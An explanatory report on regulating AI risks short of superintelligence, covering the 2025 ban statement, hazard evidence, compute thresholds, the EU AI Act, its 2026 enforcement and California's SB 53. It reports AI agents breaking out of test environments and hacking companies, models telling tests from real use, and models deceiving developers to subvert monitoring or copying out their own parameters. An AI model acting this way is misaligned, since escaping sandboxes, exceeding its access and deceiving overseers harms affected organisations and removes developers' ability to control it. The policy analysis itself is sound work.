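# Rules for AI risks below superintelligence if superintelligence is banned

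## What a ban on superintelligence would leave in place

Superintelligence is AI that greatly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it yet. A superintelligence ban would prohibit its development by law, either permanently or until certain conditions are met. All other AI, or below-superintelligence AI, would remain lawful unless another rule prohibited it. This includes models that can already find security holes in software, coach a user through laboratory work and carry out long computer tasks with little supervision. Existing and proposed rules for below-superintelligence AI come from the European Union's AI Act, laws in California, New York and Illinois, AI developers' written safety policies, controls on advanced chips, and bills before the US Congress.

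### The 2025 statement

The best-known call for a ban is the one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, published in October 2025. Its signatories want superintelligence prohibited until scientists broadly agree that the work will be done "safely and controllably" and there is "strong public buy-in". Both conditions have to hold, so a safe design would stay illegal if the public rejected it.

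Hardin (2026), writing for the institute in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, lists the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the conservative commentator Steve Bannon, President Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice and five Nobel laureates among the statement's first signatories. The AI Safety Newsletter counted more than 50,000 names. The institute released a US poll alongside the statement, in which 64% of respondents agreed that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable. According to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, that majority consists of 30% who think nobody should ever develop superhuman AI and 34% who would allow it after confirmation that it is safe. The poll deserves some caution because it comes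 from the campaign itself. A ban on superintelligence alone would not provide the strong regulation of AI in general that 73% of the same respondents backed. Only 5% wanted development to go on unregulated.

*New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, by thezvi, quotes the statement's preamble, which defines superintelligence as able to "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". Hardin's press release uses "most" instead of "essentially all", which sets a lower bar. A model that beat every living person at programming, mathematics and biology but reasoned badly about physical space might meet only the press release's definition.

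The preamble also contrasts superintelligence with "innovative AI tools", which the signatories welcome. Hardin describes these as controllable tools that solve specific problems in health, energy or education. Today's leading models are neither tools of this kind nor superintelligent. The same model writes software, answers questions about viruses and argues about tax policy, and its developer cannot always control it. Most of the present AI industry falls between the tools that the signatories praise and the systems they want to prohibit.

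### Why the ban stops at its own definition

If a ban covers only AI that "outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks", a model that falls short of that standard is lawful, however much harm it can do.

The signatories intended this. An earlier open letter from the same institute, in March 2023, called for a pause of at least six months in training any system more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. That limit was just above a product already on sale, and any developer could tell whether their next project would exceed it. The 2025 statement instead set the limit at a capability that no system has. thezvi, a blogger who signed it, stresses that it does not call for a pause now or for an end to building ordinary AI. He adds that many critics of the statement think superintelligence is years away, and that if they are right, a reasonable version of the ban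 would barely affect development in the meantime.

Dean Ball, a critic of the statement whom thezvi quotes, doubts that a ban would be so harmless. Ball could have accepted a flat "never" but does not see how existing research could continue under the "until proven safe" clause. Ball also argues that only a global body with enormous power could enforce the ban. The physicist Max Tegmark, president of the institute, replied that people rightly called for an end to child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour".

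Ball has a point about the margin. Nobody can be sure in advance which training run will produce a superintelligence, so a regulator who took the ban seriously would have to forbid some runs that would only have produced a very good model. thezvi reads the statement roughly this way, as covering any step with a substantial chance of directly creating superintelligence. Bills and draft treaties word the definition differently, so the margin varies. But even a wide margin only limits what developers may build next. It doesn't restrict the models that companies have already trained, or require anyone to test them, guard them or report a break-in. If the ban held for a decade, developers would probably spend those years improving systems just below the limit.

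### The hazards that remain

The second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), is the most complete survey of the evidence. More than 100 experts contributed to it, and it had a panel of nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. It covers research published before December 2025, and a few of its points are now out of date.

Developers have taken their most visible precautions against models helping people make biological or chemical weapons. Models can explain how to obtain and handle pathogens and toxins, and can work out why an experiment failed. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology protocols. It is much less clear how much this would help a novice, who would still need equipment, regulated materials and practical skill. Testing this directly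 could violate weapons treaties, so researchers measure performance on harmless substitute tasks. Early trials found that models gave little or no advantage over internet access, but a more recent one found a substantial advantage. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out the danger.

The evidence is firmer on cyberattacks. In a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, one AI system found 77% of the flaws that the organisers had planted in real software. In November 2025 a developer reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80–90% of the work of an intrusion. Bengio and colleagues' statement that nobody had reported a fully autonomous attack is now out of date. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in the newsletter *AISN #79* that agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic reached the internet from supposedly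 secure internal environments and hacked into companies. One target, in July 2026, was Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The US government was already worried about such abilities. It had asked Anthropic to restrict access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and OpenAI to limit the preview of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners, according to Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #77*.

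The July attack also counts as loss of control in the broad sense, in which an AI system acts outside what its developer or operator can direct or stop. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for cases in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible, and they judged that current systems could not cause this. They name three elements: the capabilities to undermine oversight, a tendency to use them, and a deployment that gives the system an opening. Some of these capabilities were already visible. Models had begun to distinguish tests from real use, which makes every safety test less informative, and the length of tasks that agents could complete alone had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

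Large-scale manipulation by AI looks more alarming in the laboratory than outside it. In an experiment with 76,977 participants, conversation with a model shifted views on policy issues by about 12 percentage points, and each tenfold increase in the computation used to train the model added about 1.8 points. But Bengio and colleagues found little sign that AI-driven influence campaigns reach many people. Distributing propaganda has always cost more than writing it, and in real life readers also hear opposing arguments.

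The Safety Report has no chapter on concentration of power, but it mentions a worry that someone who secretly tampered with a model during training could gain hidden influence over everyone who relies on it. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, describes a more ordinary version, in which power and resources become concentrated among those who own powerful AI systems or have access to them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that this can happen without any machine disobeying. It adds that concentration by itself is not a catastrophe, and that anyone who predicts one needs to explain how the influence turns harmful and why courts, elections or competitors fail to correct it. Spreading the technology widely is not automatically safe either, since somebody then has to monitor far more users.

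The last hazard is rapid job loss. About 60% of jobs in advanced economies, and 40% in emerging ones, contain tasks that AI could do or help with. Studies from Denmark and the United States found no effect on total employment, but others found fewer early-career workers in the most exposed occupations since late 2022, while the number of older workers in those occupations held steady or grew. Economists who expect wages to collapse mostly assume that AI will do nearly all tasks more cheaply than people. That is close to the definition of superintelligence, so a ban that worked might prevent such a collapse. It would not help people who have already lost work to existing AI, such as a junior translator whose clients have switched to a chatbot.

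### The kinds of rule

Legislators have fairly few tools for addressing the AI risks that would remain under a ban on superintelligence, and these tools differ mainly in when they take effect and who has to act.

A disclosure duty requires a developer to tell the public or a regulator something, such as how it tests for dangerous capabilities or that it is training a very large model. It doesn't forbid anything, so its effect depends on what regulators, journalists and competitors do with the information. Incident reporting is a disclosure duty that begins when something goes wrong, and what it covers depends on how "incident" is defined. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines on the AI Act include serious cybersecurity breaches, including cases where a model copies its own parameters out of the developer's systems.

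Disclosure relies on the developer's own account. In an audit, an official or an independent firm checks whether that account is true. The supply of competent auditors limits this approach. The European Commission has the power to evaluate models itself, but it expects outside evaluators to use inconsistent methods at first because the field is so new.

Under a licensing rule, a developer may not proceed until a government agrees. This is the strictest of the instruments short of a ban, and the 2025 statement resembles a licence that nobody can yet obtain. Liability lets people who suffer harm sue for compensation afterwards, and the threat of such lawsuits is meant to make developers careful beforehand. AI agents make liability harder to apply because a court must decide who caused the damage, and Bengio and colleagues note that when several agents interact, it may be hard to establish even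 when and how the failure occurred.

Export controls restrict the sale of certain goods or technology to other countries. For AI, the goods are mainly advanced chips, so the controls affect who can train a powerful model but not what a domestic company does with one.

Much of what developers do about risk is still not required by law. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and Bengio and colleagues describe most risk management as voluntary, with a few jurisdictions starting to make parts of it a legal requirement.

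### How the rules measure a model

A law for below-superintelligence AI has to identify the models it covers, preferably before they cause harm. Several laws use a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a rule applies. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, gives three reasons for using one. Developers can estimate the amount of computation before training starts, outsiders can check it, and using more of it costs more, so the threshold exempts small companies. Training computation is an imperfect measure of danger because better algorithms keep making it possible to train more capable models with less of it.

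The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a computer. A language model consists of parameters, adjustable numbers that may run into the hundreds of billions, and it learns from text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training has two steps. In the forward pass the computer runs the text through the parameters to get a prediction of the next token. In the backward pass it works out how to change each parameter so that the prediction improves. *ScAn-Bench* (2026), a paper on how models improve with scale, puts the forward pass at about 2 operations per parameter per token, and the backward pass at twice that. Two plus four makes six, which gives the usual approximation:

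training computation ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Take a model with 500 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens of training text:

6 × (5 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 6 × 10^25 operations

This is six times the AI Act's threshold of 10^25, above which the law presumes that a model may pose systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models. It is below California's threshold of 10^26 for a frontier model, so the same model would face the EU's stricter duties but fall outside California's definition. To exceed California's threshold with a model of the same size, the developer would need to train it on more than 33 trillion tokens. The European Commission accepts estimates within 30% of the true figure, but that margin would not change the result here, because 4.2 × 10^25 and 7.8 × 10^25 both lie between the two thresholds.

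A developer can also calculate the number of operations from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the running time in seconds, the peak speed of each chip and the share of that speed it reaches. Nvidia's H100 chip peaks at close to 10^15 operations per second. The example would take about 85 days on 16,384 H100s running at half their peak speed. Meta used that number of H100s for its Llama 3.1 405B model.

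The law partly determines which computation counts toward the total. If a developer has one of its models write 100 practice texts and keeps the best ten for training, the European Commission wants the computation behind all 100 counted, provided the texts are not public. Computation used for safety tests does not count. The model's design affects the total even more. A "mixture of experts" model uses only some of its parameters for each token, and Erben and colleagues recommend counting only those. If the 500-billion-parameter model used 50 billion parameters per token, its total would drop to 6 × 10^24, which is below the European threshold as well.

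## The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk

The European Union adopted the AI Act in 2024. It works mostly like other EU product-safety law, in that companies that sell a product in the Union, or put it to use there, take on duties wherever they are headquartered. Much of the Act concerns particular uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. A separate chapter covers general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and its strictest duties apply to models that may pose systemic risk. These duties do not ban superintelligence. A provider, the Act's word for the company that develops a model and puts it on the market, may make its models as capable as it can, but it must assess and reduce the risks and satisfy the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

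### How a model enters the class

A model can enter the class in two ways, according to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page. It may have "high impact capabilities", which the Commission understands as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or the Commission may decide that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. A model that crosses the threshold of 10^25 operations is presumed to have high-impact capabilities. If better algorithms or hardware make this number outdated, the Commission must change it, and can do so without a new law.

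Far more models count as general-purpose than as posing systemic risk. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines puts the threshold for general-purpose models at about 10^23 training operations, for models that generate text, speech, images or video. Training a model with one billion parameters on a large dataset takes roughly that many operations. By the formula in the previous section, the dataset would hold about 17 trillion tokens.

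A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or of learning that it will cross it, according to the Commission's *Article 52* page. Usually it learns this before training starts. The legislators explain in one of the Act's introductory paragraphs, reproduced on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* page, that developers plan large training runs carefully and reserve the computing power in advance. The 85-day training run in the previous section would pass 10^25 operations after about 14 days, but its developer would know this would happen when it booked the chips.

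When it notifies the Commission, the provider may argue that its model is an exception, for instance because the model is much less capable than the computation would suggest. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties end on the day it informs the provider. If the Commission disagrees, the duties apply from the day the model crossed the threshold. A provider that puts off its safety work while waiting for an answer could therefore be in breach the whole time.

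The Commission can also designate a model that nobody has notified it about, or one below the threshold. The criteria in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13* include the number of parameters, the size of the dataset and the computation used in training. The European Commission also mentions test results, the number of users and access to tools. The power to designate models matters for efficient designs such as the mixture-of-experts model described above, which can stay under 10^25 operations, and for models that become dangerous through what other people build around them.

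A designation can begin with a warning from the Scientific Panel, a body of 60 independent experts who advise the Commission. The panel can issue a warning by simple majority, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. The institute, which runs a reference site on the Act, was also behind the 2025 statement on superintelligence. A provider that objects to a designation can ask for a reassessment after six months, but must give new reasons.

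A company that modifies someone else's model rarely becomes a provider. The Commission's guidelines set the threshold at one third of the computation used to train the original, so for a model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations, the modification would have to use more than 2 × 10^25.

### What the provider has to do

Article 53 applies to general-purpose models of every size. Their providers must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give other companies the information they need to build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Open-source models are exempt from some of these duties unless they pose systemic risk. Article 54 requires providers outside the Union to appoint a representative inside it before placing a model on the market.

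Article 55 adds four duties for models with systemic risk. Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* reproduces them from the official text:

- evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial tests, in which people deliberately try to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from the model's "development, the placing on the market, or the use";
- record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay";
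- protect both the model and the hardware it runs on from intruders.

The definition of systemic risk limits all four obligations. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* defines it as a risk specific to high-impact capabilities, with a significant effect on the Union market and the potential to spread at scale. The effect may come from the model's reach or from harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. An AI-assisted cyberattack on hospitals easily fits this definition, but a translator's lost income fits much less well because a fairly weak model can cause it.

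Article 55 sets no minimum number of tests, no fixed deadline for reports and no numerical limit on risk.

### The Code of Practice

Providers can find those details in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter deals with systemic risk, and its other two chapters cover transparency and copyright. Signing is voluntary. Signatories can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act, while other providers have to persuade the Commission that their own methods are adequate.

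Signatories to the Code must always consider four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They must also look for other risks their own model might create. Pistillo (2025) points out in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a memorandum on the Act's scope, that the Code lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk. This entry would be one of the more useful ones under a superintelligence ban, since a model that can do AI research might help its developer approach the ban's limit faster than expected.

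A signatory must have a safety framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission. This is a written policy on which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it does when it finds them. The framework divides each risk into measurable tiers and states which tiers the company will accept. The company may continue to develop, release or use the model only if it judges the risks acceptable. This is the closest thing to a stopping rule in the EU's rules, but it depends on the company's honesty and judgement, because the company defines the tiers and decides which one its model falls into.

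Before release, the signatory also writes a model report for the AI Office, with the test results, the safeguards and its reasons for thinking the risks acceptable. Pistillo quotes requirements that the report describe how the company has used the model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models, and outline the techniques it plans to use to develop the model further over the next six months. The AI Office should therefore learn something about what happens inside the company, though perhaps months afterwards.

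The Code calls for independent outside evaluators as well as the company's own tests, with two exceptions. A company can skip the outside evaluators if its new model is no riskier than one that has already gone through the process, or if it searched early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 working days, and found none. Few such evaluators exist, so the second exception could apply often.

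For serious incidents, the Code turns "without undue delay" into deadlines:

| What the model was involved in | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's parameters | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

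The reporting period starts when the company learns that its model was involved, so a company that monitors its agents poorly has longer to report. Every company must then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral were among the first to sign the Code in the summer of 2025. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, objected that the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. No Chinese developer was on the first list. The European Commission describes the signatories as "most of the relevant providers". Providers that did not sign still have all the duties of Article 55, but the AI Office has to argue with each of them about what those duties mean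 because they have not agreed to the Code's deadlines and procedures.

### The Commission's powers and how it has used them

The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but models already on the market then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has had the power to enforce the duties only since 2 August 2026. It can demand information and documents, obtain access to a model and test it, and require a provider to reduce a risk. In serious cases it can request that the provider restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it, and it can fine a provider that ignores the request.

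Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* describes a further regulation, in force since 10 August 2026, that sets out how the Commission gets technical access to a model, chooses independent experts and hears the provider before imposing a fine.

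Few people do this work. The evaluation unit had 36 people just before the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). In June, Pisonero Hernández of the news agency Agence Europe put the AI Office's staff at 140, including 40 who worked on AI safety. The Office prefers to start with what it calls technical compliance dialogues, in which its staff and the provider discuss the provider's practices, and to use its formal powers only if these talks fail.

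The AI Office took its first formal step on 24 August, when it sent requests for information to providers of general-purpose models, with additional questions on Article 55 for those whose models pose systemic risk. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the requests were less simple than their title, "Simple request for information", suggested. He had found the Office very cooperative until then.

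By that time several AI agents had broken out of tests and into other organisations' systems, and in September the Commission sharpened its language. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters it was "high time" for providers to get their models under control, and mentioned recall as an option. KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) notes that the Commission had never before publicly raised a recall over specific incidents.

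In October, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient (Constantin, *'AI must remain under human direction'*, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models. The security questions included whether the companies run models in environments the models cannot escape. On 9 October the Scientific Panel held a special meeting on loss of control, whether humans can still monitor new models, and AI that improves itself.

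According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission contacted both companies again in November. It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that the newest models are harder to monitor.

These are the mildest of the formal powers. Uuk describes an open letter in which three civil-society organisations, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers asked EU leaders in November to go further, moving through evaluations to market removal and fines. The signatories' main complaint was that the most demanding duties rely on providers' own reports, and they want the EU to be able to check claims about computation and test results. In Soares (2026), *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's negotiations on the Act, similarly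 thinks the AI Office has the legal powers it needs but lacks the resources and political backing to use them immediately.

The complaint has some merit. Soares reports that OpenAI never filed the incident report that the Act required after its models escaped a test in May and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages. The reporting duty already applied then, although the Commission could not yet enforce it. A regulator that relies on companies to report their own accidents also needs a way to learn about the ones they don't report. The AI Office has opened a channel for whistleblowers, which may help.

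Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin, whom Soares also interviewed, considers market restriction one of the Act's strongest tools, but thinks it has limits. A provider can reply that it has fixed the problem, or that it has shut down the model and moved to another. Pandit also wants regulators to specify the precautions they could demand, such as cutting off a model's internet access until the provider has solved its safety problems.

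### What the 2026 Omnibus changed

The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act, took effect on 27 July 2026, a week before the enforcement powers did. It mainly delayed a different part of the law. The rules for high-risk uses, such as AI in recruitment, education or policing, now start in December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices start in August 2028. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* lists the other changes, including a new ban on AI that produces child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent.

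The Omnibus barely changed the provisions on systemic risk. The threshold stayed at 10^25 operations, the wording of the four duties in Article 55 did not change, and the Commission got its powers on the planned date.

One change strengthened the AI Office, which now also supervises certain AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, as well as AI in very large online platforms and search engines. Under the Act, a system is a model together with the parts that let people or other software use it, such as an interface. An AI agent is usually both a model and a system, and the Commission has confirmed that the rules for each apply to it. If an agent causes damage and one company made both the model and the system, a single regulator can now examine the model's training and the permissions the agent had at the time. Delaying the high-risk rules weakens protection against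 ordinary harms, because a company that lets a mediocre model reject job applicants doesn't have to meet those rules until December 2027.

### Accidents in testing

The incidents of 2026 exposed a problem with the Act's scope. Models that companies were still testing reached other people's computers, but a product-safety law normally applies only once a product goes on sale.

Several provisions support lawyers who think the Act does not cover such accidents. The Act applies to providers "placing on the market" general-purpose models in the Union. The definition in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 51* excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Article 2(8), which Apollo Research quotes, goes further and excludes "any research, testing or development activity" before a model or system is on the market or in service. All three provisions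 would seem to exclude an agent that breaks out of a laboratory test of an unreleased model.

The Commission takes the opposite view. It told Soares that the duties last "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Parts of the Act support this. Article 55 mentions risks that stem from a model's development. Article 52 requires a provider to notify the Commission as soon as it knows that a training run will cross the threshold, which suggests that the rules apply to unreleased models. Under the Commission's guidelines, everything a provider builds on the same large pre-training run also counts as one model, so a new version under test may belong to a model that is already on sale.

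Article 2(8) also has its own exception, for testing in real-world conditions, but this does not seem to cover an agent that ends up inside a real company's network by accident. The Act defines such testing as a planned trial of a system outside the laboratory to collect data on how it performs, and the companies testing these agents had intended to keep them inside the laboratory.

The Commission probably has the better argument for a model already on the market or one that reaches it later, because the duty to assess risks that stem from development would mean very little if it began after development was over. The argument is much weaker for a model that the company never releases, because nothing brings that model under the Act. A developer whose unreleased model caused a serious accident could cancel the launch and claim that it had never owed anyone a report. Gianmarco Gori of the Vrije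 Universiteit Brussel, another of Soares's interviewees, sees no consensus on the point. The Commission's guidelines don't settle it, since they don't bind the Court of Justice, which has the final word on what the Act means.

### Models that stay inside the company

A company can also use a model internally for months without selling it. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it to the public. The most capable models are often internal, and developers increasingly use them to build the next generation.

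The Act doesn't mention internal use of general-purpose models directly. Pistillo, who works at Apollo Research, which tests advanced models, argues that it covers such use anyway. The Act applies to models when a company places them on the market, but it applies to systems as soon as a company puts them into service, which the Act defines to include supplying a system for the company's "own use in the Union". A model that does useful work inside a company is nearly always part of a system, such as a coding agent with access to files and computers. Under Recital 97, if a provider builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model counts as placed on the market, so all the duties for models would apply.

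The best objection is that the same recital exempts a company's own model when the company uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A developer could describe an internal research agent that way. But the recital also provides that models with systemic risk should always be subject to their duties, so the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) interprets the exemption as not applying to them.

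Neither side can safely rely on a recital, because the Court of Justice uses recitals to interpret a law's articles but does not let them override those articles. Pistillo also considers a more direct argument, that "placing on the market" includes any business use by the provider, but admits that this would erase most of the difference between the Act's two phrases. His argument from consequences seems stronger. If the Act excluded internal general-purpose models, it would cover a company's weaker, specialised internal systems but not its most capable ones.

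Even if Pistillo is right, the Act's reach would depend on where the system and its output are used. The Act would cover a system that a US developer gives to its staff in Dublin or Paris, and perhaps one that runs in California and sends its output to them. A developer that kept both the system and its output in California could probably use it without any duty under the Act until it decided to sell. The Commission's strongest sanctions would not help much in that case, because it cannot withdraw a system from the European market if the system was never sold there.

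### Research, defence and national security

Article 2(6) excludes from the Act models and systems that a company has developed and put into service for the "sole purpose of scientific research and development". Constantin reports that some lawyers believe this puts the 2026 tests outside the AI Office's authority.

The word "sole" makes that difficult for a company that intends to sell the model. Recital 25 makes it harder still, because it treats product-oriented research separately and exempts it only until the product goes on the market or into service. The Act doesn't define scientific research, so Pistillo borrows a similar distinction from EU chemicals law, where scientific research takes place under controlled conditions and in quantities below one tonne a year, while product research includes scaling up production. By analogy, training a small model to study how deception arises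 would count as scientific research, but using a powerful agent to speed up the training of the next commercial model would not.

A developer could respond by citing another EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation, where "scientific research" is defined broadly to include technological development and privately funded work. Much of what AI companies do might qualify under that definition, but they would still have to show that it had no purpose other than research. That would be hard to show for a safety test of a model that is about to go on sale.

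The exclusion for defence is wider. Article 2(3) exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by a government or a private contractor. If a system also has a civilian use, the Act applies to that use. A company that sells one model to both the public and a defence ministry would keep its Article 55 duties for the public version, but the AI Office could not use the Act to examine what the ministry does with its copy.

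The text is less clear about a general-purpose model that a company supplies only to the armed forces, because Article 2(3) mentions systems but not models. Read literally, the article would not exempt the model's provider from its duties. The EU treaties support an exemption, since they make national security the sole responsibility of each member state, and a government that had commissioned such a model would rely on them.

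## State laws in California, New York and Illinois

A developer that uses an unreleased model only inside California may have no duties under the EU AI Act, but it does have duties under California law. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. New York and Illinois have since adopted most of its wording. All three laws rely mainly on disclosure. Developers must write down how they manage catastrophic risks, follow what they have written and report the most serious accidents, but none of the laws sets a level of safety that a model must reach.

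### Who SB 53 covers

The statute, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, divides developers into two tiers. A frontier developer has trained, or started to train, a frontier model, which the law defines as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A large frontier developer also had gross revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting all companies under common control. A laboratory therefore can't leave the upper tier by moving its models into a small subsidiary.

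The 10^26 operations include the original training run and any training the developer adds later, such as reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers. A developer that uses 8 × 10^25 operations on the first run and 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning has a frontier model, because the total is 1.1 × 10^26. A company that makes small changes to someone else's frontier model probably doesn't become a frontier developer, because that definition depends on the computing power "the person has used, or intends to use".

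At least one model crossed the threshold in 2025, though some accounts of the law still state that none has. *Landmark laws for AI transparency*, by Shen and Lim, plots the threshold against estimates by the research group Epoch AI, which put xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 above it. These estimates are plausible because xAI built a cluster of 100,000 H100 chips in 2024. At half their peak speed, that many chips perform about 5 × 10^19 operations per second and reach 10^26 in 23 days.

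These figures are outsiders' estimates, since developers rarely publish their own and SB 53 doesn't require them to. Starting by 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions and consider whether outsiders could verify who the law covers. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, earlier drafts let the Attorney General write rules on the definitions, but the final version leaves any change to the legislature.

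Both limits leave gaps. SB 53 does not cover a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, however dangerous it is. The legislature acknowledged in the bill's findings that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and need another law. Under the revenue limit, a well-funded start-up that has trained an enormous model but sells almost nothing is a frontier developer but not a large one, so most of the law's requirements do not apply to it.

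### What developers have to publish

A large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework, the law's name for a safety framework. It has to describe how the company:

- decides whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and what safeguards it then applies;
- reviews those safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company;
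- uses outside assessors;
- protects unreleased models from theft;
- responds to critical safety incidents;
- manages the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around its overseers.

The framework must also cover the company's use of recognised standards, its internal governance and its procedure for updates. The law sets the topics, but each company decides how to address them, so one could set its threshold for a dangerous capability far higher than another and both would comply. Each company must review its framework at least once a year. It may change the framework, even to weaken it, but if the change is material, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

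When a developer releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must publish a transparency report. Smaller frontier developers have to include only basic information, such as the release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. Large ones must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. Many developers already publish such information in a "system card" with each new model, and publishing it there satisfies the law. A developer doesn't have to publish a report for a model it keeps internal.

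SB 53 separately requires large frontier developers to send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. They must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. The agency's page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* links to a confidential portal for these summaries and for incident reports, which members of the public can also file. SB 53 is therefore clearer than the AI Act on internal use. However, the agency receives only the developer's summary of its own assessment, and SB 53 gives the agency no power to demand the test results. The public can't request the summaries because they are exempt from California's public-records law.

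Developers must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and large developers must not mislead anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. A statement made in good faith is lawful if it was reasonable at the time. Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must explain the redactions as far as they can and keep the full text for five years.

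### Catastrophic risks and critical safety incidents

In all three states, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing at least one of the following:

- giving expert-level help with the creation or release of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
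- committing a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision";
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risks from information that people could find in much the same form elsewhere and from lawful activity of the federal government. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as property damage. SB 53 also doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract, so a model built for the armed forces could be exempt from parts of the law.

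The wording about human oversight excludes some serious crimes. If a gang directs a model through every step of an attack on a hospital network, its members are supervising the model, so the attack may not qualify however much damage it does. Under the single-incident rule, a model could also steal $20 million from each of 100 companies in separate incidents, a total of $2 billion, without reaching the threshold. The definition doesn't mention political manipulation or job losses.

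SB 53 then lists four kinds of critical safety incident, which every frontier developer must report:

- somebody gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, its trained parameters, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
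- a frontier model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count, but this exception doesn't cover an agent that deceives its developer during a test of something else, such as its hacking ability.

The developer must report an incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must also tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

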